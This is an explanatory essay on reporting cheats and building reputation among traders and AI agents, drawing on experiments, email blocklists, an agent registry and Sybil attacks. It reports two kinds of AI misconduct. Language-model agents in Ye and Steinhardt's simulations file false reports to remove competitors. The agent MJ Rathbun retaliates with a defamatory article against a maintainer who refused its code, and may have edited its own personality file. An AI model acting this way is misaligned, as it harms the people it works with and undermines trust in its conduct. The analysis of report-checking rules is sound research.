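People readily report cheats when they lose nothing by it. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), 216 participants played three games of six rounds each. In every round, they played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 10 points, and the researchers doubled whatever the group contributed. The players then moved to new groups, so that no two met more than once in a game.

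The basic game had no further rules. In the gossip game, each player could send a note about one member of the current group to that person's next partners. In the third game, the players who received the notes could also vote to exclude one person from the coming round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded player earned nothing that round.

| Game | Average contribution in round 1 (out of 10) | Average total over six rounds (out of 60) | Change over the rounds |
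|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.91 | 17.54 | Fell |
| Gossip | 6.01 | 29.79 | Fell |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.80 | 42.89 | Rose |

The totals for the third game count excluded players as contributing nothing, and players spent 15 percent of their rounds excluded. Contributions were already higher in the first round, before anyone had received a note, so the prospect of gossip and exclusion raised contributions by itself. Players used 85 percent of their chances to send a note in the gossip game and 82 percent in the game with exclusion. They wrote more about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group, and people were more likely to be excluded if the notes about them were worse.

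Exclusion reduced earnings at first because it left fewer people to contribute and because the researchers lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 for groups of three. But by the fifth round individuals were earning more in this game than in the other two, and by the sixth round groups were too.

Excluded players contributed an average of 2.86 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while other players' contributions rose by 0.26 points over the same period. Part of the difference may be because low contributors had more room to improve. Excluded players also returned to a group of strangers, so they could not take revenge on the people who had excluded them, whereas many returning players in Solda and Villeval's experiment did. Because partners kept changing, keeping quiet about a free rider gave a player no better chance to exploit anyone, so players did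 not face Bob's temptation. The experiment shows that people will report free riders when they lose nothing by it, but it does not test whether they would do so when they could gain by keeping quiet.

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) compared reports with retaliation directly in *Gossip Versus Punishment*. They recruited 265 Americans online to play four rounds of a similar game, with new partners each round. Some participants could send notes about their partners to those partners' next groups, some could give up one point to take three from another player, some could do both and some could do neither.

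Players contributed 7.4 points per round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they could not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The option to punish had no clear overall effect on contributions. The effects on earnings were much larger. Over the four rounds, the option to gossip raised players' earnings from 55.9 to 64.3 points, while the option to punish lowered them from 65.0 to 55.2.

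Much of the benefit of gossip came from reducing the damage done by punishment. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that gossip added 13.3 points to earnings when players could also punish, but only about 3.4 when they could not. Participants who could do both were less inclined to punish, so gossip seems to have partly replaced retaliation. An AI agent that can warn others may similarly have less need to retaliate.

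Gossip also seemed to make people somewhat more trusting afterward. In a second game without notes or punishment, each participant could send up to 10 points to a new partner. The researchers tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to return. People who had previously been able to gossip sent an average of 7.9 points and returned 40 percent of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32 percent for those who had not been able to gossip. However, a later experiment, *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that people who cooperate strategically, to avoid rejection, may cooperate less with later partners.

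Wu and colleagues' experiment favored gossip in one respect, because participants had to pay to punish but not to send notes. But nobody could exclude a free rider after reading a note, and Feinberg and colleagues' results suggest that gossip works much better when people can. Some participants also dropped out unexpectedly, and the experimenters played in their place by a fixed rule.

### Email blocklists

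Mail servers have long exchanged reports of this kind automatically. As spam increased, administrators created shared lists of network addresses and domain names, usually called blocklists, to help other servers filter their mail. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) gives guidelines for running and using these lists.

Most of them work through the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. The technical website ZyTrax describes how a mail server checks a sender:

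1. The server notes the numerical address of the machine that is trying to send the message, such as 192.168.2.135.
2. It reverses the order of the four numbers, giving 135.2.168.192, and adds the blocklist's own domain name to the end.
3. It looks up the combined name in the directory, as if it were looking for a website.
4. If the sender is on the list, the lookup returns an address. Otherwise it returns an error meaning that the name does not exist.

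The address that a DNS blacklist returns is only a code, conventionally 127.0.0.2 (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). A separate text entry can give the reason for the listing. Receiving servers often include this text in the error message they send back, so the blocked sender finds out why. This partly answers Radzik's complaint that gossip never confronts wrongdoers with what they did.

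A blocklist only reports senders, and each receiving server decides whether to reject a listed sender's mail or count the listing as one sign of spam among several. A server that acts on the report is disengaging from the sender. Recipients have little reason to hide the spam they receive, because only one side can gain by cheating in email, as in Ali and Miller's buyer-first market.

Spam blocklists differ in how they remove an address. Some operators drop an entry automatically after a period without spam. Others wait until the owner asks for removal and has fixed the cause, such as a computer that criminals had taken over. Servers that check the list for each new message then start accepting the sender's mail again without anyone contacting them. A listed sender can therefore return, like an outcast in Ali and Miller's scheme.

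The main weakness is that a numerical address identifies an internet connection, which several people may use. If a hundred small firms send mail through one shared server, a single spammer can get all of them blocked. An internet provider may also reassign a listed address to a new customer, who inherits its bad reputation. Some listings do not require any spam. Levine's sample entry gives "dynamic address" as its reason, meaning an address that a provider assigns temporarily, so someone could be blocked just for running a mail server at home.

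Blocklist operators also differ in how many innocent senders they are willing to block. Egressif, an email vendor, notes that some are conservative and rely on manual review, while others list whole networks and accept the "collateral damage". Listing a whole network makes it harder for a spammer to escape by switching to a neighboring address, but it also blocks everyone else there. If the spammer moves to a different network, the listing may then block only innocent senders.

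## False reports and reporting as revenge

Blocklists can exclude innocent senders as a side effect, but someone who files a false report gets an innocent party excluded on purpose. If the vegetable marketplace removed every seller that another trader accused of short deliveries, a dishonest seller could get rid of an honest competitor just by accusing it.

### Agents that report their competitors

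Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents would abuse reports in this way. They built three simulations in which language-model agents compete for rewards over 15 rounds, have to follow written rules, and can report each other for breaking them:

- In a marketing simulation, each agent writes posts to advertise a product. Each of 64 simulated users can vote for one post per round, and votes are the agents' reward. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
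- In a chatbot contest, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same user's request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner gets a point. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, forbid harmful content and misinformation.
- In a fishery, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The remaining fish multiply, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 are left. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

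At first, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the run, and a removed agent earned nothing more. The other agents could see who had been removed, but not who had made the report.

Half the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code, so that any difference would come from the content of the training. In other runs, they used one of three sets of instructions instead of training. In the first, they told the bad agents to win at all costs. In the second, they added a hint about getting competitors removed, and in the third, they told the agents to file reports for that purpose.

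The trained bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, such as by inventing product features and user endorsements. In the marketing simulation and the chatbot contest, a much larger share of their reports were false, and the reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents explained why in their written reasoning. One reported the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Their training data contained nothing about reports or competitors. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training, and increasing the bad data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports.

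Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if a separate AI judge had not found the target breaking a rule. This judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a more capable judge identified, so some of the "false" reports were probably accurate. These misses are unlikely to explain the large gap between good and bad agents, since the same judge assessed both.

In the fishery, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch. The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of twenty agents, so removing an agent that catches 100 saves far more fish than removing one that catches 11. Even a selfish agent therefore does best to report the worst offenders. Marketers, however, compete for the same votes, so an agent gains by removing any competitor,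 honest or not.

Bad agents' reports were much more reliable in the fishery than in the chatbot contest, but the share of offenders doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the samples that Ye and Steinhardt checked, their judge flagged about 55 percent of agents in the fishery and 56 percent in the contest. Fishers may have reported more accurately because they could all see what the others had caught, while marketers saw only the most popular posts.

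Sharing a resource did not prevent false reports when the bad agents were acting on instructions. In the fishery, even agents told only to win at all costs filed far more false reports than the trained agents did. These instructed agents removed most of the agent population within three rounds, before overfishing could have an effect.

The size of the market made little difference either, although a calculating agent would have less reason to lie in a large one. If every user votes, 16 marketers get an average of 4 votes each, and removing one raises the average to about 4.3. With 64 marketers, removing one raises the average only from 1 to 1.02. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that agents may abuse reports whenever it helps at all, or that current models are not sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

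### Checking reports and scoring reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive, their name for the rule that removes everyone who is reported, with four alternatives. One of these, Checked, has a small language model read the accused agent's visible actions from the last three rounds, along with the reporter's reason. The platform removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. However, the platform has to run the model on every report, and a liar whose report fails can try again next round without penalty.

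Backfire also removes the reporter if the check doesn't confirm the report. This quickly gets rid of agents that file many false reports, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. An honest witness also risks removal if the checking model makes an error. A witness that gains nothing by reporting would therefore do better to keep quiet.

RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If the checks have confirmed v of them and rejected f, the score is

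ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent has no record, so its score starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the platform runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report therefore triggers a check by itself, but an agent with a worse record needs other reports to back up its own. After the check, the platform updates each reporter's score and resets the total.

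An agent can exploit this formula by filing accurate reports to make up for its lies. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its score stays at 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt therefore consider counting each false report three times, which replaces f with 3f. EscRepVote goes further and makes the penalty grow, so that the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

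ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

For example, an agent might have three accurate reports and three false ones. The last column of the table shows how many lies an agent could include among 100 reports and keep its score at 2/3 or higher, if it filed the accurate ones first.

| How false reports count | Score after three accurate and three false reports | Reports at that score needed to trigger a check | Most false reports in 100 |
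|---|---|---|---|
| Once each (RepVote) | 5/9, or 0.56 | 2 | 33 |
| Three times each | 5/15, or 0.33 | 2 | 14 |
| Three times each, and rising (EscRepVote) | 5/24, or 0.21 | 4 | 5 |

Under EscRepVote, an agent that keeps lying at any steady rate eventually loses all influence, and so does an honest agent that keeps making mistakes. An honest agent that is wrong once in twenty reports has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.38 after 400. This would hardly show in a 15-round simulation, but a marketplace that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

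Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by tracking the share of rule-breakers and the share of innocent agents that each rule had removed as a run went on. They converted these shares into a score, where 1 means no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table gives the results for bad agents trained on bad data and for those explicitly told to abuse reports.

| Rule | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
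|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire had both the best and the worst results against false reports in the chatbot contest. It scored 6.83 when the bad agents were told to abuse reports, because they filed so many false ones that they got themselves removed. Against the trained bad agents it scored 0.72, worse than both random and removing everyone reported. Those agents lied less often, so removing honest reporters for failed reports mattered more.

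EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent, and never scored below 1.77. In eight of the 12, it also used less computing power on checks than Checked did. An agent that makes a false report under EscRepVote loses influence but never its place, so the rule removes liars more slowly than Backfire and rarely punishes honest mistakes. EscRepVote is therefore the safer choice for a marketplace whose operators don't know what kind of agents it will attract.

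Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against trained agents in the marketing simulation, compared with 2.76 here under the same settings. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents aren't simply good or bad, and that a clever attacker could target the checking model itself. Their mathematical analysis covers one reporter with a steady habit of lying, so it doesn't rule out attacks by agents that adapt or work together, or by one attacker with many fake reviewers.

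They also tested only permanent removal, and suggest that future work try temporary suspensions or limits on how often an agent can act. Milder penalties would do less harm to innocent agents and give competitors less to gain from false reports.

### An AI agent's attack on a maintainer

A report can also be revenge on someone for refusing to deal. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. Shambaugh describes the incident in four blog posts, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent used OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision.

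On February 11, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib that made one operation 36 percent faster, according to the agent's own measurements. Shambaugh closed the pull request and told the agent that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib's rules, which *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) quotes, forbid AI agents to interact directly with the project. Shambaugh later explained that he had reserved the task for beginners, and that describing it had taken him longer than doing it himself would have.

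The agent then searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the extracts reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the agent accuses him of prejudice and insecurity, and of trying to protect his "little fiefdom". It also posted a link to the article under the closed request, with a comment telling Shambaugh that his prejudice was "hurting matplotlib" (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026).

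The agent's own account leaves little doubt that the article was retaliation. In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), published the same day, the agent described the article under the heading "Counterattack", labeled one of its searches "Research the target", and listed "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned.

Mossdorf's *WTF* reports that a day later the agent published an apology and promised to focus on the work rather than the people. But it left the original article online, which had already persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the piece. Meanwhile, the maintainers decided that the speed gain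 was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the change whoever had written it.

The agent's operator left it running for another six days, then came forward anonymously. In messages quoted by The Shamblog, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator claimed that they gave the agent very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words, and that they neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which applied only "if" the experiment had harmed him.

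The operator also published the agent's personality file, a plain-English document called SOUL.md that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session and can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also instructed the agent not to be "an asshole" or reveal private information. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have added them itself.

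Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction | 75% | It appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing were too fast for a person |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited days to come forward |
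| A person was pretending to be an AI agent | 5% | No similar attack by an AI agent was known, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

These estimates come from the person attacked and are based largely on circumstantial evidence and an unverifiable account from the operator. The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence of whether the operator sent it a message at the crucial moment. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to potential victims, because an operator could now order such attacks cheaply and on a large scale.

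In either case, the excluded party used publicity to punish the person who excluded it. Closing the request left the agent no worse off than if matplotlib had never existed. Maintainers may hesitate to refuse agents if they expect a personal attack in return, much as players in Nikiforakis's experiment punished free riders less when the targets could strike back. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because, according to The Shamblog, he recognized the author as an AI agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and could spend hours writing a response that same day. A volunteer with less time or more to hide might have accepted the code.

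The attack did not get the agent's code accepted. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that open-source projects often allow contributors to use AI but forbid autonomous agents like this one, in several cases naming OpenClaw. Projects also use these rules to deal with a flood of poor-quality submissions, so the rules are weak evidence that the attack made exclusion more common.

### What separates a report from an attack

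Rathbun's article did tell people who run coding agents something useful, that matplotlib refuses agents' contributions, but the agent could have said so in one sentence. Comparing the rest of the article with a fair warning about the vegetable supplier suggests five tests for telling a report from an attack.

| Test | A fair warning about the supplier | Rathbun's article |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | The firm paid for forty crates and received thirty | It was right about the refusal but made up the motives |
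| Does it help others decide whether to deal with the target? | Yes, because they might also receive short deliveries | Only the part about matplotlib's treatment of agents |
| Does its audience need to know? | It goes to buyers who might use the supplier | It was open to anyone searching for Shambaugh's name |
| Can the target reply where readers will see it? | The supplier's answer appears beside the warning | He had to publish his answer elsewhere |
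| Is it free of any offer to withdraw it in exchange for compliance? | Yes, and it stays on record if the supplier repays the crates | It made no clear offer, but pressed him to accept the code |

A truthful reporter has to separate what it saw from what it inferred. The catering firm knows that ten crates were missing, but it needs further evidence to say that the supplier lied about spoilage. A report can also mislead by leaving things out. The agent complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25 percent speed gain from Shambaugh and refused its own gain of 36 percent. The comparison made the refusal look worse by omitting that the task was meant for beginners.

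Many true statements don't belong in a report because they are irrelevant. Future customers don't need details of the supplier's divorce, even if the catering firm can prove them. They need the date and size of the short delivery to help them judge how serious it was. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions among AI agents should be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. It is hard to respond proportionally to a bare label such as "cheat", which could refer to a shortfall of ten crates or ten thousand.

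The right audience for a report depends on who can use the information. Mail servers handle this well because each looks up a sender only when that sender tries to deliver a message. Rathbun could have asked matplotlib's other maintainers to review the decision, but an appeal appears in its log only as a possible next step after the public attack. Publishing to everyone makes more sense when the people at risk are hard to identify, as when a supplier has sold contaminated food.

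In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the checking model saw the accuser's reason but never asked the accused for an explanation. Letting the accused respond could expose honest reporters to revenge, which the simulations avoided by keeping reporters' names secret. A marketplace could withhold the reporter's name and still show the supplier the facts, although the supplier would often recognize the delivery and could then work out who reported it. The supplier's reply should also appear alongside the report. Shambaugh answered quickly and in detail, but readers who went straight to the agent's blog were the most likely to believe it.

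Offering to withdraw a report in exchange for compliance turns the report into a bargaining tool. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few bad agents in the fishery threaten to report competitors as leverage. Even an offer with reasonable terms can be harmful. Suppose the catering firm promises to keep quiet if the supplier returns the ten crates. This may be fair to both, but a supplier that can always avoid a report this way earns 5 when nobody notices its cheating and 3, the same as from honest trade, when somebody does. It therefore gains by cheating unless its customers catch it every time.

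The firm can avoid this by accepting the crates and reporting the short delivery anyway, with a note that the supplier made up for it. The supplier still has a reason to make up for a short delivery, because other buyers will probably trust a seller that does so more than one that doesn't.

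## Knowing whom to exclude

A warning about the vegetable supplier helps other buyers only if they can recognize the supplier. The catering firm can refuse to pay for a short delivery without knowing who sent it, but every later measure depends on the supplier having a lasting identity. The firm has to recognize the supplier next week to stop buying from it, and the marketplace has to recognize it to keep it out.

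An agent can defeat exclusion by whitewashing, which means shedding a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. If an expelled supplier can register again tomorrow and buyers treat it like any other seller, it loses nothing, so the threat of expulsion doesn't deter it.

In a Sybil attack, one controller uses many false identities to distort a vote, rating or record. The supplier could invent fifty satisfied customers to outweigh one true complaint, or fifty cheated ones to discredit a competitor. Easy access to new names also undermines Ye and Steinhardt's scoring of reporters, because a reporter that has lost its influence by lying can return with a new agent's score.

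### Probation for newcomers

A marketplace that can't tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer can still make starting again unattractive by putting every newcomer on probation. Suppose that for a new supplier's first L weeks, buyers pay only after counting its crates, and the delay and extra handling cut its profit from 3 to 1 a week. An established supplier that cheats gains 2 now, returns next week under a new name, and loses 2 in each week of probation. It would lose the same amounts if it were excluded for L weeks and earned 1 a week in that time, so two weeks are again enough if δ is at least about 0.62. When names are free, probation also limits how severe any exclusion can be, because a supplier banned for life will take a new name and serve the two weeks instead.

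Every honest newcomer has to serve probation, whereas exclusion affects only cheats and the few innocent members a group expels by mistake. Two weeks of probation costs each newcomer 4 in lost profit. If suppliers stay in the market for 50 weeks on average, about 4 percent of them are on probation at any time.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when people can change names freely. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the complete record of every name, but anyone can freely take a new one.

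If players could not change their names, they could sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who had just broken the rules. When they can change names freely, a defector escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead trust newcomers until anyone defects, and then defect forever. That threat deters a calculating player, but a single mistake or malicious player ends all cooperation, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

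In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1) and mistakes are rare, the paper's formula requires established players to defect in about 58 percent of meetings with newcomers. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

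The proof that no other arrangement does much better has two main steps:

1. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and starting again.
2. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer income from newcomers to established players. A pair earns 1 in total when an established player defects against a cooperating newcomer, but nothing when both defect.

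By this reasoning, a new supplier's dues should benefit someone, as a discount benefits the buyer, rather than go to waste, as when crates are left in a warehouse. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, and that people trading cards for the game Magic expected whoever had no reputation to send their card first. They also say that an online group for parents of premature babies began verifying its members after a girl had deceived it for months, and that the suspicion put off some newcomers.

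An entry fee could replace these dues, but a single fee may not work for everyone if traders differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A player gains 1 by cheating, so the fee must exceed 100 to deter wealthy players. A poor player who expects to earn about 10 in total would then not join.

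### Starting small

Friedman and Resnick assume that every name has a public record. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, examine markets with no records, where traders know only what happened in their own dealings. A cheat loses its current partner but can immediately find another who knows nothing about it. Trade at a constant level then gives no protection, because a new partnership is worth as much as the old one. The start of a partnership has to be worse than what follows, so that a cheat is worse off when it starts again.

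In the vegetable trade, starting again next week has to cost the supplier at least 2/δ to cancel the gain from cheating, which is about 2.2 when δ is 0.9. One week of probation costs 2, which is slightly too little, and two weeks cost 3.8, which is more than necessary. The supplier could instead earn 1 in the first week, 2.75 in the second and 3 from then on. One of the best customs in Ghosh and Ray's model also moves from a waiting period to one intermediate step and then to full trade.

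Gifts can also make it costly to start a new partnership. *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) shows that a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust even if the gifts are useless. Their uselessness helps because traders who exchanged equally useful gifts would both break even and could start again with someone else for free. Ghosh and Ray give expensive engagement rings and lavish business dinners as examples.

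But each pair of traders has a reason to skip the slow start. If the catering firm and a promising new supplier trade fully from the first week, both gain, as long as everyone else still makes newcomers wait. If every pair does this, a cheat can start again with any partner and lose nothing.

Ghosh and Ray answer that some traders will cheat at every opportunity, so caution also benefits the pair. The catering firm places a small first order to find out what kind of supplier it has, much as some lenders give new clients a small "testing loan". Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, had already found that cooperation in such communities begins with a testing phase. A buyer that tests newcomers for this reason is protecting itself, since it would test them even if that deterred nobody. But testing is worthwhile only if there are enough cheats,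 so the custom may weaken in a market with almost none.

Older partnerships should also be more reliable, because the partners have more to lose. Ghosh and Ray cite Macchiavello and Morjaria's evidence that when political violence disrupted supplies in Kenya, rose exporters cut deliveries less to clients they had served longer.

### One trader with many names

Probation makes each new name costly, but a rich enough trader can still acquire fifty of them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analyzes this problem in networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers. The copies protect the file only if the computers are separate. If they are all one machine under different names, its owner can delete every copy.

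Without a trusted authority, a network can test whether two names belong to different machines only by setting them a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves that such tests have severe limits:

- An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants.
- If the tests don't all take place at the same time, one machine can pass them one after another under any number of names.
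- If members can vouch for newcomers, an attacker that controls enough names can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

"The Sybil Attack" (Douceur, 2002) concludes that only a central authority can rule out Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, in a large network, except under unrealistic assumptions. That authority can be an organization that allocates internet addresses. Email blocklists, for example, rely on these organizations because a spammer can't make up its own address.

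### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for giving AI agents names and reputations without a central authority. It launched in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). Someone who registers an agent receives a token that represents the agent's identity and can be sold. The token can link to a file describing the agent's services and how to reach it.

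Any account can then rate the agent, except those of its owner and authorized operators. A rating has a number and up to two labels that the reviewer chooses, such as "uptime", and can link to evidence such as a payment. Reviewers can withdraw a rating but not erase it, and anyone can attach a reply. Readers choose which reviewers and labels to count, and the registry returns the average of those ratings.

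For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, few of which offered a service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
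| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To identify Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's account back to its original funder and flagged reviewers who shared one. A shared funder is indirect evidence, since a company may fund several employees' accounts, and strangers may withdraw their first coins from the same exchange. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but some of the behavior is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of these accounts never did anything afterward.

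Faking a reputation is cheap because the registry uses a plain average and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to 0–100 would help only a little. An agent with five ratings that average 80 needs five more scores of 100 to reach 90, and the median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined needed only one. On Base, this costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents.

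Depending on the blockchain, 98.7 to 100 percent of ratings also came with no evidence of a real transaction, such as proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, 92.6 percent of the ratings that did claim a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry doesn't check these claims, so a false reviewer can make one up.

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes:

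- Give every label a fixed scale, and replace the plain average with a median or a similar measure that one extreme score can't move far.
- Tie each rating to a verified payment or task.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example by requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating to be false.
- Limit the combined influence of all accounts that share a funder or a proven identity.

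They leave testing these changes to others. A median offers little protection to an agent with only two honest ratings, the average number on Ethereum, because three false ones would determine the median. Requiring payment isn't enough either, because a seller can pay itself through a false customer and get most of the money back. A deposit or fee that the seller can't recover would be harder to get around.

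Reputation on ERC-8004 may matter less to agents than the number of registered agents would suggest. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted 34,019 agents on Ethereum by June 9, 2026, and found that about 95 percent had no recorded clients. Agents rarely rated each other. A reader replied that much of the activity may take place off the blockchain, where this kind of count would miss it.

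### What should carry the reputation

Even a registry that is run honestly has to define what each name refers to. When the supplier's agent ships less than was ordered, buyers could blame the running program, the language model behind it, the firm that operates the agent or the company that developed the model. Which of these the name should refer to depends on whether the reputation is meant to predict what an agent will do or to give someone a reason to keep it honest.

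*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. Each ID would link to information such as the system's documentation and past incidents, which could concern the instance, its user, or every version of the system.

Excluding a single instance of an AI agent deters little, because its operator can close it and start another within seconds. A model's record can help buyers predict weaknesses common to all its instances, such as a tendency to obey hidden instructions in a message. But thousands of unrelated firms may use the same model, and honest ones shouldn't lose customers because a dishonest one gave it bad instructions. Buyers should report shared weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them, although losing one buyer will hardly affect a company with millions of users.

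Reputation should usually attach to the operator, because the operator keeps the profit from short deliveries and can change the agent's instructions. This works only if somebody can trace the operator, and nobody could trace MJ Rathbun's.

| What the operator does | What should happen to the record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs more copies of the agent | All copies share it | A new copy could otherwise cheat and disappear |
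| Switches to a new model | It continues, with the date of the change | The operator is the same, but past deliveries are weaker evidence of how the new model will perform |
| Rewrites the agent's instructions | It continues | Buyers usually can't see the change, and one sentence could turn an honest agent into a cheat |
| Sells the identity | It stays visible, but the new owner serves probation | The new owner didn't earn the reputation |

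Copies that share a reputation record should also share one vote, or an operator running fifty copies could rate its own suppliers fifty times. Sharing a record means that an attacker who hijacks one copy damages the reputation of all of them, but this gives the operator a good reason to protect every copy.

Chan and colleagues suggest similar rules for instances. A saved session would keep its ID when the user reopens it. If a user takes one conversation in two directions, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original. A model that is trained further would get a new system ID, also linked to the old one. Without such links, every update would be a chance to whitewash a bad record. Users could still break a link by copying a conversation into a new session, but a record attached to the operator would survive this.

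Friedman and Resnick discuss work by Tadelis showing that traders who can sell a well-regarded identity when they retire have a reason to stay honest until then. But the identity may pass to a less skilled trader.

A market in names can even deter cheating if good names are scarce. A supplier with a δ of 0.9 gains by cheating and buying a new name the following week only if the name costs less than about 2.2. An honest newcomer would pay up to 3.8 to avoid two weeks of probation, so the price would probably be too high for cheating to be profitable. But if an operator can put a thousand names through probation at once by having them trade with each other, names become cheap and no longer deter cheating. Probation should therefore require real deliveries to independent buyers, not just time.

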